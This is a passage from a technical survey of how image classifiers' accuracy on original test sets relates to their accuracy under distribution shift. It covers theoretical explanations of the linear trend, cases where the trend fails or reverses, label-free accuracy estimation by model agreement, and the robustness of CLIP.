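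Mania and Sra also left out one of the 67 ImageNet models, a Fisher-vector model. Including it would have added 12,870 shares, of which 666 broke the requirement. This model also lies near the line, so the conditions may not be necessary for a line, though they are sufficient. Mania and Sra could not explain why this model's shares changed so much.

Their analysis casts doubt on whether the probit scale has any special meaning. On ImageNet, a line on the probit scale had an $R^2$ of 0.998, compared with 0.988 for a single line in raw percentages, but two joined line segments in raw percentages reached 0.997. With tighter parameters that cover 95% of the shares, the lowest new accuracies the theory allows also lie close to the probit line. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit might be a "fortuitous consequence" of models falling near this limit.

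This explanation comes closest to real classifiers because anyone can measure its conditions, and they could have turned out false. But measuring them requires labels for the new images, and anyone with those labels can compute the new accuracies directly. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding an existing line than for predicting a new one.

### Wide networks with random features

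Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that an exact line exists for a simplified neural network with two layers. The first layer has fixed random weights and turns each input into $N$ numbers, called random features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines these features into a prediction. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and its error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

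The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the true value is a linear function of them, with noise added to the training labels. The shift is a covariate shift, since it changes the covariance of the inputs but not the relation between inputs and true values. The results hold in the limit where the number of input dimensions, the number of training examples $m$ and the number of features $N$ all grow in fixed proportion.

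If $N$ is larger than $m$ and training puts no penalty on large weights, their formula for the error on either distribution has the form

$$E = A + \frac{m}{N-m}\,C$$

The constants $A$ and $C$ differ between the original and the shifted distribution, but neither depends on $N$. Both errors are therefore linear functions of $m/(N-m)$, and plotting the error on the shifted distribution against the error on the original gives a straight line with slope $C_{\text{new}}/C_{\text{old}}$.

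Suppose $A$ is 0.10 and $C$ is 0.05 on the original distribution, and they are 0.25 and 0.10 on the new one. With twice as many features as training examples, the error is 0.15 on the original distribution and 0.35 on the new one. With three times as many, the errors are 0.125 and 0.30, and with eleven times as many, they are 0.105 and 0.26. Whenever the original error falls, the new error falls by twice as much.

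Unlike the difficulty model, this theory restricts the slope. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift *hard* if it moves the inputs' variation from directions in which the training data vary a lot to directions in which they vary little, because a model learns less about the latter. When the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. They compared this with results for ImageNet models and found a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on TopImages, the easiest version of ImageNetV2.

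The agreement is encouraging but only qualitative, because the theorem concerns squared error and the ImageNet results concern accuracy. Slopes in raw percentages also depend on how high the scores are. The same step on the probit scale corresponds to fewer percentage points at 85% than at 75%, so if good models score higher on the new test set than on the original, the slope can be below 1 without any of the effects in the theory.

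The proof also compares only networks that differ in width alone, and changing the number of training examples would change $A$ and $C$ as well. Real models stay on their line even when researchers change the architecture or the amount of training data. The theoretical relation is strongly curved when there are fewer features than training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues liken this curve to the bend in the real data at low accuracy, where models close to guessing do about equally badly on both test sets. A penalty on large weights also makes the relation deviate slightly from a straight line.

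### Agreement between models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a related pattern that these theories also need to explain. When accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other follows a line with the same slope and offset, and otherwise agreement doesn't follow a line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so researchers can use this pattern to estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled images.

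In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied this pattern in random-feature models. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and distinguished pairs that share their training data, pairs that share their random weights and pairs that share neither. Whether disagreement follows a line depends on which of these the two models share and on how many features they have. When it does, the slope is the same as for error, but the offset can differ.

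The reason is easiest to see for wide models that share neither data nor weights. A model's error consists of its bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and its variance, which is how much predictions scatter around that average. The expected disagreement of two independent models is twice the variance. In the setting of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the bias doesn't change with width once there are more features than training examples. On each axis, disagreement is therefore twice what remains after subtracting a constant from the error, so the disagreement line has the same slope as the error line but is generally higher or lower.

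If the offsets also differ for real classifiers, estimates based on agreement will be too high or too low by a similar amount for every model. Lee and colleagues found their theory broadly consistent with experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted images from a small version of ImageNet, and tissue images from different hospitals, although these data do not meet the theory's assumptions.

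Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on the original data rises when the training data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error on new data and give conditions on the noise and nuisance features under which the bound is large.

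### How the explanations compare

In all four explanations of the straight line, roughly one quantity determines a classifier's accuracy on both test sets. This quantity is the classifier's skill in the difficulty model, the alignment between $\theta$ and the class centres in the Gaussian model, the classifier's place in the order in Mania and Sra's account, and its width in the random features account. The accuracies follow a line less closely when another property of the classifier also affects them, such as the angle between $\theta$ and the shift.

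| Explanation | Where the line is straight | Models it covers | What could have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty model | Probit accuracy | Any that find the same images hard | A curve on probit axes |
| Gaussian data | Probit accuracy, with no offset | Linear classifiers with two classes | No better fit with matched noise |
| Mania and Sra | Raw accuracy, approximately | Any that make similar mistakes | Little overlap between models' mistakes |
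| Random features | Squared error | Random-feature models of different widths | Slopes below 1 on harder data |

Mania and Sra's account has the best direct evidence, because they measured its conditions on the models and test sets that produced the original lines, but it is also the least precise. The Gaussian model better explains the lines' precision and passed a test designed for it, but only for data much simpler than photographs. The two accounts are compatible, because the first describes how models' mistakes overlap and the second describes data on which many different classifiers respond to a shift in the same way.

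None of these theories can predict the slope and offset for a new set of photographs before anyone has tested models on it. They also do not explain why such different classifiers misclassify the same images. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the shared training data, the kinds of model researchers use, or something else, but they do not answer the question.

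## 2021 to 2026: where the straight line fails

The straight line fails when a shift affects something that differs between equally accurate models, such as which image features they rely on. Researchers have found several such shifts, including some where models that do better on the original test set do worse on the new one.

### Tumour images from an unseen hospital

Camelyon17 contains small image patches from tissue samples of breast cancer patients. A model predicts whether a patch contains any tumour tissue. The training images come from several hospitals, and the shifted test set comes from another, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently.

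Miller and colleagues trained a range of neural networks and random-feature models on these images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance level with two classes) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it does not come only from random differences between runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation tighter. Heavily distorting the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

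A common explanation is *underspecification*, which means that many models fit the original data equally well. One network might rely on the shape of cells and another on the colour of the stain. Both do well on images from the original hospitals, but the second may fail where the stain looks different.

The test set may also contain less information than its size suggests, because patches from the same slide look alike. If thousands of patches behaved like 50 independent images, a score of 75% would have a 95% interval of about ±12 points. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with distorted copies of a few. Doing this to the test set made accuracy on the shifted data vary much more than doing it to the training set did. Similar patches could therefore explain some of the spread on Camelyon17, though probably not all 45 points.

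### Why the direction of noise matters

Miller and colleagues' noise experiment on CIFAR-10 shows how much the direction of a shift can matter. For the same models, the straight-line fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise varied most in the directions where the images themselves vary most.

The Gaussian model shows why if the two classes, centred at $c$ and $-c$, share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ instead of being round. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an original accuracy of

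$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) = \frac{\theta^\top c}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

Noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction adds $s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ under the square root, which gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})}{\sqrt{1 + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta)}}$$

The denominator depends on $\theta$, so two classifiers with the same original accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy. If the noise instead has covariance $k\Sigma$, the denominator is $\sqrt{1+k}$ for every classifier, so they all stay on one line.

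For example, suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate. One relies on a broad pattern of light and dark with a standard deviation of 2, and the other relies on a fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction lowers the first to 89% and the second to 68%. If the noise instead has a quarter of the images' variance in each direction, both fall to 87%.

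Photographs resemble this example because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so broad patterns vary much more than fine detail. Noise that is equally strong in both therefore obscures the detail first. In the theoretical setting, penalising large weights makes a classifier more robust to such noise, because features that vary little need large weights to affect the answer.

Covariance does not fully explain how closely the results follow a straight line. Even with matched noise, the fit is looser than the 0.99 that the same team found for artificial fog. They also found that each type of corruption produced a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but did not explain why.

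### Images that a ResNet-50 got wrong

ImageNet-A is a model-selected test set covering 200 ImageNet classes. It contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, drawn from labelled images on Flickr, DuckDuckGo, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on this set against ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Weaker models scored close to 0.5%, the rate for guessing among 200 classes. Above the bend, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2.

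The selection rule produces such a bend when models make similar mistakes. Suppose that a stronger model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does, and that the selecting model is right on a share $r$ of the candidate images. The selection removes all of these. A weaker model then has no correct answers left, while a stronger model with accuracy $a$ on the candidates scores

$$\frac{a-r}{1-r}$$

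on the images that remain. The score is zero up to $a = r$ and then rises with a slope of $1/(1-r)$, which is 5 if the selecting model was 80% accurate on the candidates and 10 if it was 90% accurate. Real models don't overlap this neatly, but the measured slope is of a similar size.

ImageNet-A therefore makes models like the ResNet-50 look unusually bad and later progress look unusually fast. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. When Swag, a model-selected test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

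If people choose images without looking at any model's answers, there is no reason to expect a bend in the chart at any particular network's accuracy. On such test sets, Taori and colleagues found that the initial drops were smaller and the gap closed more slowly.

### When better models do worse

A shift can also make the line slope downwards. This requires a cue that helps on the original images but misleads on the new ones. Suppose a model must tell cows from camels. In the original pictures, 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, but in the new ones only 10% of each do. A model that uses only the animal's shape is 85% accurate on both sets. A model that uses only the background is 90% accurate on the original set and 10% accurate on the new one. If a model uses the background for a fraction $q$ of the pictures and shape for the rest, its accuracy in percent is $85 + 5q$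 on the original set and $85 - 75q$ on the new one. Accuracy on the new set therefore falls by 15 points for each point gained on the original set.

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but no falling lines. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that such studies had tested too narrow a range of models. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

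One study started with ten convolutional networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 dataset had trained from different random seeds. It froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every original network, accuracy on the hospitals used in training and accuracy on a new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed, although accuracy on the training hospitals varied very little.

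To cover a wider range, the team also trained 24 last layers at a time and penalized them for responding to the same features. It then became obvious that accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, peaked and then fell. When the team plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had seen.

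Teney and colleagues then trained standard networks on five other datasets and found inverse relations, to different extents, on four of them. One was Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the kind of bird. They recorded accuracy after every pass through the data. The pass with the highest original accuracy was often a poor choice for the new data, so using original accuracy to decide when to stop training can miss the best model.

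The team's theorem concerns linear regression with two kinds of features. Some features keep the same relation to the answer in both distributions, while the relation of *spurious* features changes. If the change is large enough, adding a spurious feature lowers the error on the original distribution but raises it on the new one. When error on the new distribution is plotted against error on the original, the line through two models that differ only in that feature then slopes downward.

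Teney and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show how common falling lines are. They studied only one dataset in depth and applied the diversity penalty only to the last layer of frozen networks. The trade-off is also not fixed by the task, since on Camelyon17, methods that build in knowledge about the images beat the team's best results on both the familiar and the new hospitals.

Still, the results weaken Miller and colleagues' suggestion that a close correlation would let developers focus on a single metric. They also raise a problem for studies that keep only the models with the best original accuracy. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark with deliberately misleading backgrounds, reported no correlation in either direction. Teney and colleagues replied that every method in that comparison had an original accuracy of 98% to 99%, which is too narrow a range to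 show much of the relationship.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues studied another cause of falling lines, the combination of wrong training labels and nuisance features. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Because the features that identify the class predict the correct label, the network has to memorise a wrong one using nuisance features, such as a particular speck in the background. This may do little harm on images from the original distribution, but it does more when a shift changes those features.

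Their theorem covers a linear classifier and a shift that leaves the useful features alone. It has three conditions:

- The classifier's weights on the nuisance features it uses are neither tiny nor extremely large.
- On average, the shift moves these features in a direction that counts against the classifier's answer.
- The classifier's original answers are not too far from the decision boundary.

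Under these conditions, a lower bound on the chance that the shift flips a correct answer rises quickly with the number of nuisance features in use. In the simple case where $k$ nuisance features all have weights of the same size $w$, the chance is at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\gamma - C/(kw))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average shift against the classifier, $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies, and $C$ is the largest distance from the boundary, measured as the classifier's raw score. For $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2w$, the bound is 36% with 10 nuisance features, 80% with 20 and over 99% with 50.

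More training data can lower accuracy on a shifted distribution when some labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, and gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels. As they added training examples, accuracy on the original distribution rose but accuracy on the shifted one fell, because the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise the additional wrong labels. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose.

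The same effect appeared with images. In one experiment, networks had to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five. The colour was linked to the label, but more weakly in the shifted test set. Accuracy on the original and shifted test sets rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were.

The other experiment used satellite images, with an artificial link between region and label in the training set. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Networks that fitted all the noisy labels formed a falling line, while those that did not fit them all formed a rising one. Networks trained on clean labels also formed a rising line, with a stronger relation.

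A noise level of 50% is much higher than in a carefully checked dataset, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. It also complicates the findings on misleading cues, because the artificial link between region and label reversed the line's slope only when there were also wrong labels. Teney and colleagues found falling lines without adding wrong labels. They compared different stages of training and, on Camelyon17, varied the features that models used, which may be why they found trade-offs that a comparison of fully trained networks would miss.

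### Can a benchmark with a clean line test for misleading cues?

On many popular benchmarks, ordinary training gives the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, and models with higher accuracy on the original test set also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful changes in cues that they are supposed to test, so the results don't show that misleading cues rarely do harm in practice.

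In the cow example, if the share of animals on their usual background fell only from 90% to 88%, the model that uses the background would score 88% on the new pictures, still ahead of the 85% for the model that uses shape. The line would slope upwards even though one of the models uses only the background.

An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that a test of this kind is useful only if the link between the misleading cue and the label reverses or weakens enough in the new data. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data. *Spawrious* had raised a similar objection to the satellite benchmark, whose newer test images do not reverse the misleading links in the training data.

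The satellite experiment by Sanyal and colleagues is evidence against judging a benchmark by the line alone. They added a misleading cue to the training set, tested on the ordinary test set, and still got a rising line when the labels were clean. The line can therefore rise even when a misleading cue changes between training and test, provided that models differ more in general skill than in how much they use the cue.

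Another reply is that people do use classifiers on newer satellite pictures and on pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. A benchmark can correctly measure accuracy in these situations without testing what happens when a cue reverses. This is compatible with Salaudeen's own statement in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that models need more robustness to misleading cues in "some critical situations". If so, the dispute is mostly about what people can justifiably claim from a benchmark's name and results.

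Average accuracy can hide failures even when the overall results fit a straight line closely. If a better model gains 5 points on nine tenths of the new images and loses 20 points on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 2.5 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups with OODSelect, a method that uses gradients to choose images on which the usual relation does not hold. They found groups of images with recognisable shared content in several widely used benchmarks. Kaplun and colleagues had earlier found a group of CIFAR-type images on which models with higher original accuracy score lower.

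However, this kind of search chooses images by looking at models' answers, much as ImageNet-A's makers did. Mania and Sra found that the weaker of two ImageNet models is often right on a few percent of the images that the stronger one gets wrong. Collecting those images gives a set on which the weaker model scores higher, even if the images have nothing in common. A group is better evidence of a misleading cue if people can say what its images share and if models that weren't used to choose it also depart from the line on it.

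### Why replicated test sets are different

A straight line depends on equally accurate models losing similar amounts of accuracy under the shift, not on the size of the loss. Every standard model loses 10 points or more on ImageNetV2, yet their accuracies still form an almost perfect line. On Camelyon17, by contrast, some models lose nothing and others lose 45 points.

Replicated test sets avoid most of the causes described above. They use the same sources and similar search terms as the originals, so a cue such as grass behind a cow should be about as useful on the new images as on the old. Their makers also chose the images without looking at any model's predictions. Teney and colleagues place ImageNetV2 among the mildest shifts, where improving accuracy on the original test set is a good way to improve it on the new one. They expect the relation to weaken as shifts grow and more cues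 become misleading, though they call this ordering informal.

The objection that studies look at too few stages of training is also weaker here, because ResNets stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 throughout training. Small groups of images could still behave differently, since the line describes only average accuracy.

### Checking for a line without labels

Someone with new images usually doesn't know whether their shift resembles ImageNetV2 or Camelyon17, and labelling the images is expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, turned the link between networks' agreement and their accuracy into a check that needs labels only for images from the original distribution. The simplest version works as follows:

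1. Take several networks trained on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled images from the original distribution.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the original images and how often they agree on the new ones.
3. Plot the agreement rates on probit axes and fit a straight line. If the points lie close to it, accuracy probably follows a line too.
4. Apply the slope and offset of the agreement line to each network's original accuracy to estimate its new accuracy.

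On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. For ResNet-152, whose original accuracy is 0.782 on the probit scale, the estimated new accuracy is $0.972 \times 0.782 - 0.274 = 0.486$, or 68.7%. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%.

Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version, ALine-D, which uses each pair's own agreement on the new images. If two networks agree less often than the line predicts, the method lowers its estimates for both. Each pair gives one equation for the average of its two unknown accuracies, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each accuracy. The table compares ALine-D with ATC, which counts the new images on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from the original data.

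| Test set | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement | Average error of ALine-D (points) | Average error of ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

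The check correctly distinguishes shifts where accuracy follows a straight line from shifts where it doesn't. But the accuracy estimates can be poor even when the agreement line is tight. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.768, a difference too large to be chance. The estimates there are off by almost 4 points on average.

The method also applies to fewer kinds of model than the accuracy line does. For nearest neighbours, random forests and other older classifiers, the slope and offset for agreement do not match those for accuracy. Baek and colleagues could not explain why neural networks are different. However, users do not need to train many networks. Checkpoints from a single training run gave estimates with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

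*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 when the method ranks the models in exactly the right order, 0 when its ranking is useless, and −1 when the order is exactly reversed. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. "Stability" measures how often a model keeps its answer after a slight change to the image. COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the new images with the true labels on the original ones.

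| Test set | Agreement | ATC | Stability | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.850 | 0.717 | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.807 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | −0.513 | 0.668 |
| Waterbirds | 0.473 | 0.219 | −0.194 | −0.883 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.853 |

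Agreement had a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. It worked well on all three replicated test sets, but on Camelyon17 and CheXpert it tended to rank the worse models higher. No method was reliable on every dataset. The scores for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are not directly comparable, because the models differ and it is harder to rank models whose accuracies are close together.

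All the methods had trouble when the test set consisted of a group for which a usual cue is wrong. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training images are women, so models tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Networks that share this mistake also agree with each other, so neither confidence nor agreement reveals the error. Yu and colleagues tested the role of the cue by predicting accuracy separately for each class of another dataset, where the groups had no strong misleading link. The failures did not occur there.

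Baek and colleagues did not study falling lines, so a close fit for agreement is not reliable where such cues are likely. A small labelled sample is a useful safeguard. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, labelling 400 randomly chosen new images gives an estimate that is off by less than 2 points on average, a smaller error than ALine-D's on Camelyon17.

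## 2021 to 2026: models pretrained on web data

Before 2021, extra training data had lifted a few models one or two points above the line on ImageNetV2 but had not lifted others above it. Then a network trained on web images and their captions scored almost 6 points above the line. Researchers have since studied what causes this gain, why it shrinks after further training on ImageNet, and whether the comparison with ImageNet-trained models is fair.

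### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used it to train models on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it, without anyone sorting the pictures into classes.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training uses batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, and the task is to work out which text belongs to which picture. If $u_i$ is the vector for picture $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for text $j$, both scaled to length 1, their similarity is $s_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a number that CLIP also learns. Training minimises

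$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when picture $i$ is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The second is small when text $i$ is more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and choosing the class whose caption is most similar. This is called *zero-shot classification* because the model was not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. In practice, the team used several differently worded captions for each class and averaged their vectors.

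ImageNet played a part in CLIP's development, even though CLIP is tested on it zero-shot. Radford and colleagues collected the training pictures by searching for ones whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 queries, including every entry in WordNet. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so the search covered all of them by name. The team also says it repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP.

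### Half the usual loss on ImageNetV2

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. To see how unusual this is, we can use a line that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted to the published scores of Recht and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{new}) = 0.9225 \times \mathrm{logit}(\text{old}) - 0.4896$$

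On the line for ordinary networks, an original accuracy of 76.2% corresponds to 64.2% on the new images, a loss of 12 points. CLIP lost 6.1 points, scoring 70.1%, so its effective robustness, its distance above the line, is about 5.9 points.

PNASNet, the best network in the 2019 study, scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2, 2 points more than CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with the corresponding standard models on seven natural shifts. The CLIP models had higher effective robustness on all seven shifts, and higher accuracy on all except ImageNetV2.

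Some of the 5.9 points may have little to do with robustness. A zero-shot model has not been trained on ImageNet's labelling conventions, such as when an elephant counts as a "tusker", so it makes some errors that a little training would correct. Suppose a model on the line, with 85.4% on the old images and 75.8% on the new ones, lost 10.8% of its correct answers on each set to such errors. It would score 76.2% and 67.6%, which is 3.4 points above the line, without being any better at classifying new photographs.

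An experiment by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, supports this concern. They tested a CLIP model with more than a hundred combinations of caption wordings and class names, including captions padded with random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. They concluded that caption wording was not the source of CLIP's robustness.

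CLIP's loss is also smaller than 8 points, Engstrom and colleagues' largest estimate of the loss caused by unclear images in ImageNetV2. They calculated that figure from ordinary ImageNet networks, so other models can lose less.

### Larger gains on sketches and ObjectNet

CLIP's advantage is much clearer when the new pictures differ more from ImageNet's. The table compares it with FixRes, the Instagram-trained network that was the best model in Shankar and colleagues' comparison of models with people. The last column shows a version of CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Scores are percent accuracy from Radford and colleagues.

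| Test set | FixRes | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, last layer trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.4 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 59.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 80.0 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet (varied poses and backgrounds) | 57.8 | 70.0 | 66.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP is 10 points behind FixRes on ImageNet and 8 behind on ImageNetV2. It is nevertheless 9 points ahead on renditions and 12 ahead on ObjectNet. On sketches the two are nearly level, but EfficientNet-L2, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy in this comparison at 88.3%, scored only 47.6% there. (ImageNet-R and ObjectNet have fewer classes than ImageNet, so their scores are not directly comparable with the first row.)

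Radford and colleagues report that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. That figure is for an average over seven sets, and on ImageNetV2 CLIP closed about half the gap. The average also benefits from CLIP's freedom to use any class name. Two of the seven sets consist of video frames with broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers count an ImageNet model as right if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" itself. Giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets. On ObjectNet, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.3%.

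Training the last layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points, but on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet it fell by 3 to 5. Much of the gain therefore carried over only to pictures collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's. The CLIP team could not say whether the model had learned misleading cues or something else specific to ImageNet.

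### ImageNet networks applied directly to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 allows a simpler test because ImageNet also covers its classes. Miller and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and classified them with networks trained on ImageNet, limiting the networks' choices to the relevant classes. These networks had never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training did not favour its test images over those in CIFAR-10.2.

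The accuracies of models not trained on CIFAR-10 formed a second line, below equal accuracy on both test sets but closer to it than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues read this as evidence for both explanations in "harder or different". Training on CIFAR-10 seems to bias a model towards patterns that work better on the original test images than on the new ones, which accounts for part of the drop. Models without that training still lose some accuracy, so the new images also seem to be harder for current models.

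Fine-tuning the ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 brought them back to the ordinary line. They became more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but their accuracy on the new images was only what the line predicts from their CIFAR-10 accuracy. Miller and colleagues found this surprising, since a network that starts with no bias toward CIFAR-10 might be expected to stay less biased than one trained on it from scratch. Two CLIP models applied zero-shot were slightly above the ordinary line but below the one for ImageNet networks, so training on web captions did not give the most robustness here.

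On satellite images, fine-tuned ImageNet networks also stayed on the line for networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife camera photographs they formed a separate line. The position of that line depended on the weight decay used in fine-tuning. The team suggests, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied views of animals could help with pictures from an unfamiliar camera, whereas satellite pictures are all taken from directly overhead.

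These results fit the Gaussian theory of the line, in which pretraining data can move a model off the line if those data contain information about the shift.

### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways, including its captions, loss function and training pictures. Fang and colleagues changed these separately. Earlier studies had shown that training on random subsets of the same data moves a model along the line, so they did not need to retest the number of pictures.

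To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's training pictures came from Flickr, so they looked up the titles, descriptions and tags the photographers had written there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original text. For 94% of the pictures, the text contains the name of the class.

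They then trained one network on images and their captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images and their class labels. Both followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues' line gives 23.0% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised the new model's accuracy but not its robustness relative to that accuracy.

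In the second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web pictures but removed almost all of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone to recognise differently distorted copies of the same picture. To train it as a classifier, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one class, and discarded the text.

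| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

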